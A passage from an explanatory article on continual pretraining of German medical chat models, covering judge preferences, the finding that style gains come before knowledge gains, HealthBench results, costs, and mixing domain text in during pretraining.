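The preferences of the judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, also need checking. A second judge, GPT-4.1, examined the replies for specific faults and found fewer invented facts and omissions in those from the merged 7B models. But it also found mixed languages in 207 of the merged Mistral 7B model's 216 replies, compared with 12 for the original. GPT-4.1-mini still preferred the merged model, so either the stray words were minor or it gave them very little weight. German doctors might not share that preference.

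### Medical style arrives before medical knowledge

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, from the same research group, examines the training more closely. The team trained eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on one pass through the 9.5-billion-token German medical collection. They saved 18 checkpoints of each model and merged each checkpoint with the original chat model before testing. They used GPT-5-mini to compare the merged models' written replies with those of the original, and multiple-choice questions to measure medical knowledge.

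To see how quickly each kind of improvement arrived, the team fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. If $y_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the level the curve approaches and $x$ the number of training tokens, the curve is

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A-y_0)\bigl(1-10^{-x/c}\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the number of tokens needed for 90% of the gain. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy. On these curves, a typical model has made 74% of its preference gain after one billion tokens but only 48% of its knowledge gain. After three billion tokens, the size of the hospital's archive, the figures are 98% and 86%. If the hospital stopped training early because readers liked the replies, the assistant could sound like a doctor before it had learned much medicine.

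The results suggest but do not establish that preferences level off sooner than knowledge. Two of the knowledge curves were too irregular to use, and preferences levelled off first in five of the remaining six models. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.06, so a difference at least this consistent would appear about 6% of the time if the speeds were really the same. With only six models, a two-sided test of this kind can't give a value below 0.03 even when all six agree. The learning rate was also still high at the early checkpoints, so a complete three-billion-token run might end with more knowledge than the curve suggests.

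No doctor checked the judge's decisions, which is another reason for caution. The team chose GPT-5-mini because it agreed well with a stronger model, not with clinicians. Two further measurements still support the idea that style changes first. When the judge rated separate qualities, scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving in the models that learned most. A simple comparison of word frequencies, made without a judge, showed that 90% of the change in the models' wording had occurred after a median of 1.9 billion tokens, although only five of the eight curves were clear enough to use.

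The finished models also did less well on HealthBench, which scores health conversations against criteria written by physicians. On 180 German prompts from the test, only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5 7B and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B, scored above their originals. Qwen2.5 7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18 out of a possible 1. Qwen3 8B, the largest model and one of the newer generation, scored below its original on HealthBench and slightly below it in the judge's preferences. Most of the prompts were machine translations, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a general improvement in clinical conversation.

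Adaptation did bring some models closer to larger ones. Qwen2.5 7B's preference score against the unadapted 14B model rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. This could be worthwhile for a hospital that can't run the larger model. Training the 7B model took about 250 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost around $500 at the price the Olmo team used. The hospital would spend far less on a trial run than on having clinicians judge the results.

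Both German studies started only from chat models, so they can show whether domain training followed by a merge improves a chat model, but not whether training the base model first would have worked better. Neither study tested its models on IFEval or harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the merges fully restored the original models' chat behaviour.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* suggests document retrieval for work that depends on precise facts. The hospital should therefore include the unadapted chat model with retrieval in its comparison. If that version matches the trained assistant on local protocols, it has the advantage that staff can update a guideline without retraining.

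### Mixing in domain text during the original pretraining

All these experiments add domain text to a finished model. A developer still training a base model could instead mix the text in from the start. Researchers have tested this by pretraining one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. Some runs used only general text, while in others up to 5% of the tokens came from a 300-million-token collection of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the domain collection.

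Early exposure lowered the final loss on unseen domain text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The music model matched the best result of ordinary pretraining with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. On proofs, a one-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a three-billion-parameter model that saw proofs only during fine-tuning. Early exposure also improved accuracy on competition mathematics by up to six points. Replaying general text during fine-tuning did not close the gap.

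Early mixing seems to help because the general text around each domain document makes memorisation harder. Models began to overfit after about five passes during fine-tuning, but could see the same collection more than 30 times during pretraining and still benefit. After $T$ pretraining tokens, the domain test loss roughly follows

$$A\,T^{-b} + C + G\,T^{g},$$

where all the constants are positive for the mixtures that eventually overfit. The first two terms are the loss on the training text, which falls as training continues. The last is the gap between training and test loss, which grows as the model memorises. The best proportion of domain text therefore depends on the length of the run. For music, 10% worked best in runs under 30 billion tokens, but 2% was best after about 240 billion.

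Model developers and large companies that can afford to pretrain a model are best placed to use this approach. A hospital that starts from a downloaded model is too late to use it, and it could hardly give its patient letters to a developer to include in a public model. Pretraining the small model also costs more than fine-tuning one three times its size. Its lower running costs make up the difference only after about a trillion tokens of use, which would take a thousand doctors 27 years if each used 100,000 tokens a day.

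The experiments also stopped at fine-tuning on domain text, and none of the models had alignment training. An organisation that pretrained its own model would still have to turn it into an assistant, and these results don't show how much of the early advantage would remain after that.
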